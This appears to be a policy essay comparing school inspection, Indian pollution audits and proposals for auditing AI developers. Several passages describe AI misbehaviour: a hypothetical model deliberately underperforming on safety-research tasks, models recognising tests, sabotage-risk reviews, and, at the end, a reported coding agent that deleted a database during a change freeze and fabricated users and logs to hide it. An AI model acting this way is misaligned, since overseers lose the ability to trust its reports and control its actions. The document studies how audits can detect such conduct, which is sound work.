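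Mc Brearty also cites a 2024 survey in which only 29% of schools agreed that Ofsted had achieved its aim of being trusted, although 67% were satisfied with their own latest inspection. These figures are compatible if school leaders mostly fear a rare but disastrous outcome. One headteacher said that one bad experience outweighed seven good ones. Similarly, a regulator that treats nine honest AI developers gently and punishes the tenth harshly as an example may lead all ten to disclose less.

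### When the verdict is wrong

Bokhove and colleagues argue that inspectors' verdicts need to be most reliable where the consequences are worst. A headteacher is likely to lose their job if inspectors grade the school "inadequate", so confusing that grade with "requires improvement" matters much more than confusing "good" with "outstanding".

Even a small error rate can produce many unjust fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 schools deserve to fail. Inspectors catch 45 of them, but also wrongly fail 2% of the other 950, which is 19 schools. So 19 of the 64 failed schools, about 30%, did not deserve to fail. Those schools lose a few days if a fail leads only to another visit, but their headteachers may lose their jobs if it can lead to dismissal.

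Severe consequences could also make verdicts less accurate. An auditor who knows that failing a company will shut it out of Europe may look harder for a reason to pass it. Harsher consequences would then lead to more unsafe developers passing, as well as more harm to safe ones that fail.

### Ruth Perry and the end of single grades

Ruth Perry was the headteacher of Caversham Primary School in Reading, which Ofsted inspected in November 2022 for the first time in 13 years. She died in January 2023. In December 2023, Heidi Connor, the senior coroner for Berkshire, concluded that Perry's death was suicide, "contributed to by an Ofsted inspection".

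In *Ruth Perry*, a report on preventing future deaths, Connor (2023) found that parts of the inspection lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity. Connor stressed that the focus should be on the system, policies and training rather than on any individual inspector. Ofsted had almost no training or published policy on responding to a school leader in distress. Its confidentiality rules and the long wait for the final report made matters worse. Ofsted (2023) accepted the findings and apologised for the part its inspection had played.

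Connor also criticised the grading system by comparing two imaginary schools. One was good in every area but had safeguarding problems that it could fix quickly, and the other was dreadful throughout. Both would have received an overall grade of "inadequate" and, if council-run, could have faced conversion to an academy and job losses. The inspection team's longest estimate for fixing Caversham's safeguarding problems was 30 working days.

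One death cannot show how often inspections cause serious harm, and Connor found that the grade was only part of what distressed Perry. But the comparison between the two schools shows a fault in the system, however rare such harm is. If a problem that takes six weeks to fix gets the same label as complete failure, a school has a strong reason to hide it during a two-day visit. AI developers would have the same reason to hide small problems if they could lose a certificate for an outdated access list just as they could for a dangerous model.

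Ministers abolished the single grade in September 2024. Ofsted also began to give schools three months to fix their safeguarding before a final judgement, if that was their only serious weakness. This second change addressed the case of Connor's first imaginary school more directly than abolishing the grade did.

### School leaders under report cards

When Mc Brearty assessed the planned report cards in mid-2025, most interviewees expected inspections to become more stressful. They saw "many more ways to fail" because inspectors would grade more areas. Surveys published in autumn 2026 suggest that report cards have not solved the problem of stress.

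Ofsted commissioned the research company IFF to survey schools, nurseries and colleges that it had inspected between January and April 2026. Ofsted (2026) emphasised the positive results. Most respondents (88%) said that inspectors had behaved respectfully, and more thought the benefits outweighed the negatives (48%) than thought the opposite (31%).

Schools were less happy than these totals suggest. Richards and Norris point out in *An Alternative Interim Report on School Inspection* that only 253 of the 694 responses came from schools, while 384 came from nurseries and other early years providers. Among schools, 48% reported that the inspection had harmed staff's mental wellbeing "a fair amount" or "a lot", and almost nine in ten did when lesser effects are included (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Nine in 10 schools report negative Ofsted wellbeing impact*).

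Richards and Norris are former inspectors who campaign for a different system, but their point about the totals is fair. They also note that 73% of the invited schools did not complete the survey. This could bias the results in either direction, since unhappy leaders might be keener to complain or too tired to respond.

The headteachers' union NAHT found more distress among its members. Powell told MPs that more than four in five of the leaders it surveyed said inspections had harmed their wellbeing and mental health, and that more than half had considered leaving the profession earlier than planned after an inspection. NAHT concluded that the new framework was having a worse impact than the old one, according to Tes' *Half of heads consider quitting amid ‘increased inspection intensity’* (2026). In October 2026, ASCL's council declared no confidence in Ofsted's leadership to deal with the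 damage (Whittaker, *ASCL council passes no confidence vote in Ofsted's leadership*, 2026).

The unions are campaigning for change, and people who had a bad inspection may be more likely to answer their surveys. Inspections also had a poor reputation before report cards. In a 2023 survey by Mc Brearty's charity, 82% of senior leaders said inspections harmed staff's mental health and wellbeing. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether things have got worse, but they offer little evidence that removing the single grade made things much better.

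One likely reason is that the label changed more than the consequences did. Governors, parents, job applicants and the government impose the four losses that schools fear; Ofsted, as Mc Brearty points out, imposes none of them. These groups can react to a report card much as they reacted to a single-word verdict. AI regulators could face the same problem if they replaced a pass-or-fail certificate with a dozen coloured ratings, because customers might treat any red rating as a fail.

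The changes that Powell announced in December 2026 deal more directly with consequences. Schools that show they can improve will get more time and support, and Powell told MPs that inspections should not be a test of a headteacher's personal performance. Schools will also be able to get help from a government improvement programme before an inspection. But asking for help means admitting a weakness to the department that can replace the school's management, so some of the schools that need it most may not ask.

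### Lower stakes in Scotland and Wales

The University of Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards* compares Ofsted with the inspectorates of Scotland and Wales, using 435 publications, three focus groups and a conference. It concludes that England should first address the "pervasive fear and performative compliance" that have built up over the past 15 years, and blames much of the fear on politicians' rhetoric and media coverage of schools.

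Wales stopped giving schools summary grades in 2022, and its inspectors now describe strengths and weaknesses in prose. Scottish inspectors still use a six-point scale, but a poor result normally leads to further visits and help from the local council rather than a new organisation taking over the school. Both countries still attach consequences to poor inspections, and Wales still puts its worst schools in special measures.

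The Birmingham researchers recommend something similar for England. Inspectors, councils and trusts would work out improvements together, and Ofsted would update a school's report card if a follow-up visit showed it had met the standard. They also suggest adding a senior member of the school's staff to the inspection team. This might encourage more honest conversations, but it would give the school more influence over the evidence and the grade.

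It is hard to know whether lower stakes make Scottish and Welsh schools more honest with inspectors, because these schools also differ from English ones in how they are run, how much parents choose between them, and how the press covers them.

Lower stakes do not remove distress either. *The possibilities and problematics of school evaluation* reviews research in which Flemish teachers reported moderate to severe stress around inspections, even though poor verdicts had relatively limited consequences. The paper's own survey covered secondary teachers in Northern Ireland, where inspectors publish their findings and the stakes are high, and these teachers thought the emotional strain outweighed the improvement. Their view is weak evidence about whether inspection is worthwhile overall, because teachers feel their own stress directly but may not notice every improvement in their school.

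Wales also provides some of the best evidence for the other side. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (2013), by Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth, compares schools in Wales, which stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results in 2001, with schools in England, which continued. Welsh schools became markedly less effective relative to English ones, except those that had been near the top of the tables. The study concerns exam tables rather than inspections, but it suggests that removing public pressure can harm pupils at the schools that most need to improve.

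### What disclosure costs an AI developer

An AI developer that publishes a fault in its own model takes several risks. Someone harmed by the model could use the disclosure in court to show that the company knew about the danger. Regulators may open an investigation or write stricter rules. Investors may worry about delays and lost sales. Rivals learn from the mistake without doing the work of finding it, and a rival that never looked for the same fault may appear safer.

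Disclosure can also benefit a company. Outside researchers may help to explain the fault, and customers may trust a company that reports its own failures. A company also looks better if it reveals a problem before a journalist or former employee does. At present, it can usually choose when to publish and how much detail to give, and no auditor will lower its grade for disclosing the problem.

Developers already publish some unflattering evidence. OpenAI describes some of the misbehaviour it found while testing its models in its system cards, and Anthropic disclosed how often its models seemed to treat an audit as a test.

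Developers find some faults only by looking for them. Suppose staff suspect that a model is quietly doing worse work on safety research than on other projects. They give it matched coding tasks, half described as safety research and half as research to make AI more capable, and it completes fewer of the tasks described as safety research. The company's monitoring had missed the behaviour, and nobody can find the cause.

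A graded, punitive audit would probably not produce a report like this. The monitoring records would show little wrong, so an auditor reading the company's file would have no reason to ask for the comparison. The finding depends on staff testing their suspicions with experiments. If each new fault lowered the company's grade, managers would have a reason to leave a suspicion alone, and lawyers would have a reason to remove the admission that nobody knew the cause.

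Incidents that harm outsiders are a harder case. If a developer's agent broke into another organisation's database, the victim might eventually find out, but a legal duty to report could reveal the break-in months before the developer would choose to. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders also cannot tell how many other incidents a company has kept private. System cards are good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish damaging findings when no grade depends on them, but not that it publishes all of them.

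### Making honesty cheaper than concealment

Regulators could protect developers that report their own incidents, as American aviation has done for pilots since the 1970s. Pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

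Another option is to punish concealment more heavily than the fault itself. Suppose a developer finds a fault that carries a $10 million fine, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it unaided. Reporting the fault costs $10 million, while hiding it costs $1 million on average. The extra fine for concealment would have to exceed $90 million for reporting to cost less than hiding. Combining this policy with a lower fine for self-reported faults works better than either policy alone. If the regulator cut the fine for self-reported faults to $1 million, any extra fine for concealment would be enough.

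Now suppose the developer also loses $20 million of business when customers hear about the fault. Reporting it costs $21 million even with the reduced fine, while hiding it costs an average of $3 million before any penalty for concealment. That penalty would now have to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper. A regulator can waive its own fines, but it can't stop customers from leaving once they hear about the fault. It could keep the reports confidential, as California's SB 53 does for the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state, but then customers and other developers learn less.

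Another weakness of penalizing only concealment is that a developer's safest legal strategy may be to test less, since it cannot conceal faults it never discovered. Regulators would therefore also have to require certain tests, and preferably run some themselves.

The third option is to make separate bodies responsible for improvement and punishment. England already does this formally, since Ofsted inspects schools and the Department for Education decides what happens to them. This has not made headteachers feel safe, because Ofsted publishes its findings and the department acts on them. Separation protects candour only if the body that learns about a problem can withhold some of that information from the body that punishes.

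Keeping reports anonymous would be difficult with the largest AI developers. NASA can conceal which pilot filed a report because there are thousands of pilots, but a detailed account of an advanced model's failure may identify its developer even without a name. The improvement body would also need to break confidentiality when a fault put people in immediate danger, and developers would know this when they decided what to report.

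A regulator could reduce the dilemma further by basing penalties on how a developer responds to a fault. A developer that reported a problem would get a deadline to fix it and a return visit to test the repair, and would face severe penalties only if it failed to act. This fits the school evidence reasonably well, because inspectors also returned to the schools that improved after narrowly failing. But some faults are too dangerous for a deadline, and the regulator would immediately have to stop the developer from using the model. A developer that expected this would still have a strong reason to hide its worst findings, so the regulator could not rely on the developer's documents to reveal them.

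## Who inspects, who pays and what they can see

If developers have a reason to leave their worst findings out of their documentation, someone else has to look for those findings. Most proposals give this job to an "independent" auditor, but people often use that word to cover three different properties. Auditors are independent if the audited company cannot reward or punish them for their verdict. They have expertise if they understand what they are auditing, and access if they can see first-hand evidence.

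An auditor can have independence, expertise or access without having the other two. A journalist who reads a system card may be independent, but probably can't judge its section on biological weapons or check the tests behind it. A biologist whom the developer pays to review that section has the expertise, but sees only the pages the developer sends and may want another contract. A junior compliance officer may be able to open every log in the company, but works for the company and may not understand them.

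The government funds Ofsted, and schools cannot choose their inspectors. Freelance inspectors who also help to run schools may still sympathise with the schools they inspect, but no state school pays for its own inspection. Research on Ofsted therefore provides little evidence about auditors whose clients choose and pay them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could cause serious pollution must submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly if plants no longer chose or paid them.

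The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Auditors also visited each plant three times a year to measure its pollution, but they depended on the plants for work.

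Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
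- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported nearly 85%. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings and 19% of the engineers' were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without its readings looking suspiciously low.

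Under the new system, the gap between reported and measured compliance shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

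The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, which probably explains why those plants responded most. More honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced back-checks could still win customers by being lenient if plants hired their own auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately.

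An AI regulator could copy most of this system. It could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If ten developers each needed two audits a year at $1 million apiece, the levy would have to raise $20 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size. Developers would have to keep the version the first auditor tested so that the second team could test it too.

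Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy works only if a second measurement can show whether they were right. A second team can check how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it cannot measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would also help less in a field with few auditors, since each would keep auditing the same developers.

### What entry, sampling and interviews add

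Inspectors' powers vary a lot between countries. *Exploring the multifaceted nature of school inspectors' power dynamics* (Gardezi, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) compares Dubai, Ireland, New Zealand and Pakistan. In Pakistan, officials visit schools every month and record, among other things, whether teachers are present. Teachers can lose pay for unauthorised absence. New Zealand has moved the other way, and its "evaluation partners" mainly help schools evaluate themselves. Most of the reports it publishes describe a school's context, strengths and goals for the next three years, much as a safety framework describes a developer's plans.

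Officials can check a school's attendance register by counting the teachers themselves, but they need expertise to judge how well those teachers teach. Gardezi and colleagues interviewed school leaders and inspectors about what makes schools act on feedback, and found that schools are influenced both by expertise and useful information and by rewards and penalties. They warn that relying too heavily on either kind of influence can weaken the other. Their study does not test whether stronger inspection powers make verdicts more accurate.

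There are still good reasons to expect that they would. Letting inspectors or auditors choose the sample limits how far an institution can select its own evidence, as staff at Northgate did when they looked for weaker pupils' books that were not too weak. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and its model fails four. The developer could show an auditor ten passes and no failures. If the auditor instead picked ten of the 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be about 96%. This works only if the auditor has a complete list of the tests, so the auditor also needs a way to find any tests the developer left off.

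Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. In Ofsted's study of paired inspections, one lead inspector started to worry about a school only after pupils mentioned bullying. An AI auditor could ask engineers, without their managers present, whether anyone had skipped a check to meet a launch date.

### AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for giving AI auditors such powers. They want outside auditors to verify what the leading developers claim about safety and security, using information that the companies do not publish. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves, since audits differ greatly in depth. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates.

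| | Time needed | Feasible from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years, with continuous access | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

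**AAL-1** covers a single AI system. The auditor sends questions to several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, and can see its written reasoning. The auditor also reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, as well as obvious gaps between a company's policies and its records. But the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and would probably miss deliberate concealment or a written procedure that staff ignore.

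**AAL-2** adds partial access to the inner workings of the main systems, samples of training and test logs, and records of how the company made decisions. The auditor interviews staff from several departments and repeats some of the company's tests. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness, selective reporting of test results and rules that staff do not follow. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

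At **AAL-3**, auditors have full access to every model and may examine any system, decision or relevant member of staff. They monitor the company continuously and check its use of computing power against the training runs it has declared. This should catch most concealment, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding.

**AAL-4** is for cases where auditors must assume the company will cheat if it can. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced visits, inspect the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level of certainty to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, auditors could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

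At AAL-1, the auditor therefore tests the model directly but assesses the company mostly from documents. At AAL-2, the auditor bases the verdict mainly on first-hand evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

AAL-2 is probably feasible now. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. This access sounds deeper than AAL-1, but whether it would support an AAL-2 audit depends on what the team may examine and publish. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technology that nobody has shown to work across a whole company.

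The proposal also sets stricter rules on independence at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, and the developer can pay the auditor at any level below AAL-3. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent payment should start at a lower level. Auditors there could take measurements at the chimney with the right equipment and still file a false reading, so deeper access would not have solved the problem. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this point, since they call for progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

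A common rule in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven to stay under 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it, so it might need other customers or public money.

An audit can also be too narrow, as critics said of HireVue's. For example, an audit of a developer's well-protected public chatbot would miss a riskier internal model with access to its own code. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that consider how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and how auditors designed their audits depended heavily on the information they could get.

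### Who examines AI systems now

Providers that assess themselves under the EU's AI Act should have the expertise and access they need, but they are not independent. Notified bodies must be competent and impartial, but the provider can usually choose which one to hire and pays its fees, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Davis and colleagues add that the Act gives auditors little guidance on how to carry out such audits.

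Government institutes such as the UK's AISI do not depend on developers for their budgets. AISI also has specialist staff, but it has relied mainly on developers' agreement to let it test unreleased models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It still published an unflattering account of how Mythos 5 behaved in its July test. The European Commission has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, which puts it in a stronger formal position, but it needs enough experts to use that power.

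Reviewers invited by developers can have excellent access, but the developer decides how long it lasts. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. An evaluator that accepts no money can still fear losing access to the next model. Standard contracts would help, particularly if they guaranteed the right to publish and specified when a developer could end the arrangement.

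### Licensed and unlicensed evaluators

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess the leading developers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

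Evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This happened in Gujarat, where the market price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. The ban on payment by result would not prevent such competition, because a strict auditor could still lose the next year's contract.

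The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic had said it wanted. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law.

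A regulator needs some way to remove bad auditors, and it can license auditors without prescribing every test. Strict licensing could be a mistake at this stage, because nobody yet knows the best way to audit an advanced model and early rules could protect established firms that use poor methods.

Critics of the draft prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what the licensing rules would have to cover, including conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding, minimum requirements for assessments and grounds for losing a licence. An earlier version of the bill would also have required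 developers to give these organisations "sufficient access to company materials", according to a summary by its sponsors quoted in Cybersecurity Dive.

This would be a clear improvement on self-certification, but it may not be enough. Gujarat's regulator could revoke auditors' certificates, but the auditors still filed false reports. In the summary, developers also retain their own verifiers, which suggests that they would choose among the licensed firms. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competition will lead verifiers to improve their methods. It might, but only if verifiers win work by being accurate. If developers choose their verifiers, a verifier may win more work by being lenient. The official who issues the licences could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to developers and paying a second team to repeat part of every fifth audit.

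The government could instead do all the testing itself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* objects that the necessary tests do not exist yet. That is a good reason for having several organisations invent tests, but not for letting developers choose who runs the tests.

### Objections to deep access

Developers have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their most sensitive material. An auditor who works for several of them could carry one company's training methods to another, even unintentionally. Companies considering a merger already deal with this problem by giving confidential documents to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises and computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks. This would protect documents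 fairly well, but auditors would still remember what they had learned, so a temporary ban on working for rivals after an audit may also be necessary.

Security is a more serious concern. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Each extra person with access to the weights gives a thief another route to them. But auditors can often test a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial by Anthropic and AISI of secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. The trial used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so we don't yet know whether the hardware would work for larger commercial ones. For now, auditors could do the most sensitive work in the developer's building.

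The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. Many experts have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one, and a strict ban on such ties would exclude some of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, while recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under the lead auditors' direction. An audit team could also combine specialists from several organisations. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office monitor whether there are enough verifiers, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks bills.

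Until there are enough good audit teams, regulators will have to ration deep audits. They could send the best teams to the few developers whose models could do the most damage and accept lighter checks elsewhere, provided auditors state in each published verdict what they could not see. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could fare better by refusing access than by granting it.

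## When an audit document is evidence of safety

As long as good audit teams are scarce, auditors will base most verdicts about AI developers on documents, so they need to know which documents deserve weight. Passing an audit is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe developers are more likely to pass than unsafe ones. If both would pass 95% of the time, a pass is not evidence of safety, even if the file is long and the auditor is honest.

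### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, and 70 have adequate safeguards while 30 do not (all numbers here are invented). An auditor who only reads files passes 95% of the adequate developers, or 66.5 on average, and 80% of the inadequate ones, or 24. Of the 90.5 that pass, about 73% are adequate. A customer who ignored the audit and picked an applicant at random would have a 70% chance of getting an adequate one, so the audit adds very little information.

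If the auditor also made spot checks, such as repeating a few of the developer's tests, and only 20% of the inadequate developers passed, there would be six of them alongside the same 66.5 adequate ones. A developer that passed would then have a 92% chance of being adequate.

Statisticians call the ratio of the two pass rates a likelihood ratio. It is about 1.2 for the file review (95 ÷ 80) and 4.75 with spot checks (95 ÷ 20). Multiplying the odds before the audit by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. With spot checks, odds of 70 to 30 become about 11 to 1, or 92% as before. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 30 of the 100 applicants were adequate, an applicant that passed would have a 67% chance of being adequate with spot checks and a 34% chance without them.

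The table shows how some of the problems found in schools would change these figures, starting again from 70 adequate developers in 100:

| | Adequate developers that pass | Inadequate developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passed is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **File review** | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| **File review, machine-written files** | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| **Spot checks** | 95% | 20% | 92% |
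| **Spot checks, auditors disagree** | 81.5% | 29% | 87% |
| **Spot checks, developers coached** | 95% | 40% | 85% |

The row on disagreement assumes that 30% of verdicts depend on which auditor does the work and are effectively coin tosses. Disagreement weakens a certificate more as evidence if developers can shop around. If an inadequate developer can try up to three auditors, each with a 20% chance of passing it, it has a 49% chance of finding one who will. Nearly every adequate developer would pass too, so a developer with a certificate would have an 83% chance of being adequate.

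A regulator could instead require developers to pass two audits. Only 4% of inadequate developers would pass both, and 98% of certified developers would be adequate, although about a tenth of adequate developers would fail. But these figures assume that the auditors make mistakes independently. Two auditors who read the same misleading test report will probably make the same mistake.

Coaching does harm if it teaches inadequate developers only what auditors look for, but it can also lead them to fix their safeguards. If ten of the thirty inadequate developers fixed their safeguards after hearing what the auditor would check, and the other twenty just learned to pass 40% of the time, about 90% of the developers that passed would be adequate, and ten more developers would be safe.

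Language models mostly affect the file review, because they can write a risk assessment but cannot change what an auditor finds by testing the product. They make a pass on the file almost useless as evidence of safety. A fail becomes slightly more informative, since 68% of the developers that fail are now inadequate, compared with 63% before.

Nobody knows the real pass rates for AI audits. The pass rate for inadequate developers matters most, and researchers could start to estimate it by giving auditors files with known faults.

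### Conditions for an informative document

A developer whose safety work is inadequate can produce some documents as easily as one whose work is adequate, so auditors cannot use those documents to tell the two apart. Five conditions make a document harder to produce without doing the safety work, though research on schools supports some of these conditions much better than others.

The document should contain a claim specific enough to be false. "We take misuse seriously" is compatible with any level of safety, but "the model refused 1,960 of 2,000 requests for help with weapons" would be false of a model that complied with most of them. School inspection research supports this condition only indirectly. Inspectors in the workbook study had trouble with words like "considerable", which shows only that vague terms make verdicts less consistent. The condition rests mainly on the argument that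 a sentence true of every developer cannot help an auditor tell good developers from bad ones, which is hard to dispute.

Someone must also be able to check the claim against something its author does not control. This condition has the strongest support. Independent tests in India showed that official records of pupils' achievement were badly inflated. In England, tests at pupils' next schools suggested that the gains after failed inspections were partly real. An outside check can therefore expose a false record or support a true one. The evidence is best for exam results, because few other parts of school life have an independent test.

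Ofsted applied the same principle to teaching. From 2019 its inspections centred on "deep dives", in which inspectors examined a few subjects by visiting lessons, looking at pupils' work and talking to people. The conversations gave inspectors context, but Muijs thought relying purely on what people said "would be problematic".

A document is also more informative if people made it in the course of their work rather than for the audit. Staff at Northgate wrote lesson plans in a special format for their inspectors, and Muijs did not want to see "Ofsted lessons" return. This is moderate evidence that people tailor what they prepare for inspectors. But none of these studies compared the accuracy of working records and documents written for inspection, so the advantage of working records is partly an inference.

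Working records can also lose their value once people are judged on them. For example, the Workload Challenge teacher who could not enter a falling result was keeping a working record.

Reviewers can at least separate documents that already existed from those written for the review. METR did this in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, distinguishing existing internal materials from staff answers to its questions. The existing materials included a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's stress-testing team. That critique deserves more weight than a reply written for METR, although the team may have expected outsiders to read it.

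The auditor should choose the sample. The school evidence for this is thin, since most of it comes from the books that staff picked out at Northgate. The argument for random sampling is based on probability and doesn't depend on the school evidence.

Finally, the developer should face a penalty if the document doesn't match the facts. If a developer caught with a false test report can simply correct it and apply again, it has little reason not to submit the false one first. For schools, this condition rests on reasoning alone, because no school study cited here tests whether penalties for false documents make documents more accurate. Schools improved after failing inspections, but that is evidence about their effort, not their honesty. Auditors in Gujarat did report more honestly when checks and pay rewarded accuracy, but the experiment changed several things at once.

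The conditions also depend on each other. A penalty for false claims has no effect if the claims are too vague to be false, and a specific claim is safe to invent if nobody will check it.

### Policies, test results and incident logs

A governance policy is usually weak evidence of safety. It describes what a company intends, it is written for outsiders, and the company can publish the same text whether or not anyone follows it. A policy is more useful if it contains a definite promise, such as delaying a release when a model exceeds a set score on a test. That promise is still weak evidence when it is published, but an auditor can return after the next few releases and ask whether the rule ever delayed one. Emails from engineers who missed a launch date because of the policy would be much better evidence than the policy itself.

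A test result in a system card is specific, and an auditor with access to the model can repeat the test. Its weaknesses as evidence are that the developer chose the test and that the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

Both appear in a review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how much the alignment tests could detect. The model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

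METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic does not control what its users notice and report, so this evidence is more independent than the company's tests. Its strength depends on how likely the danger is to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose a model capable of catastrophic sabotage had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks. Weeks without an incident would then be only 1.1 times as likely with a safe model as with this one (100 ÷ 90). The same weeks would be strong evidence against a fault that showed up every day.

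Better access can also reduce the developer's control over the sample, because an evaluator with enough access can look for evidence that the developer would have left out of its own report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

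An incident log has the advantage that engineers need it for their work, but a short one is hard to interpret. Suppose a careful developer has ten incidents in a year and notices nine, while a careless one has forty and notices four. The careless developer has the shorter log, so an auditor who rewards short logs will prefer the wrong company.

The auditor can test the developer's log instead of counting its entries. They can collect twenty complaints directly from customers and check how many appear in the log. They can also stage a harmless incident, with the agreement of one senior manager, and see whether anyone records it. A log that contains eighteen of the twenty complaints is good evidence that the developer notices problems, even if the entries reflect badly on the developer.

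### Records that nobody writes

Software can automatically record an AI agent's actions, including each command it ran, each file it changed and the results. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that developers should rely on such records rather than on an agent's own account of what it did.

They call evidence "hard" if a program can verify it without trusting the agent, for example by rerunning tests. An agent's statement that the tests passed is "soft", because agents do misreport their work. In one case they describe, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion.

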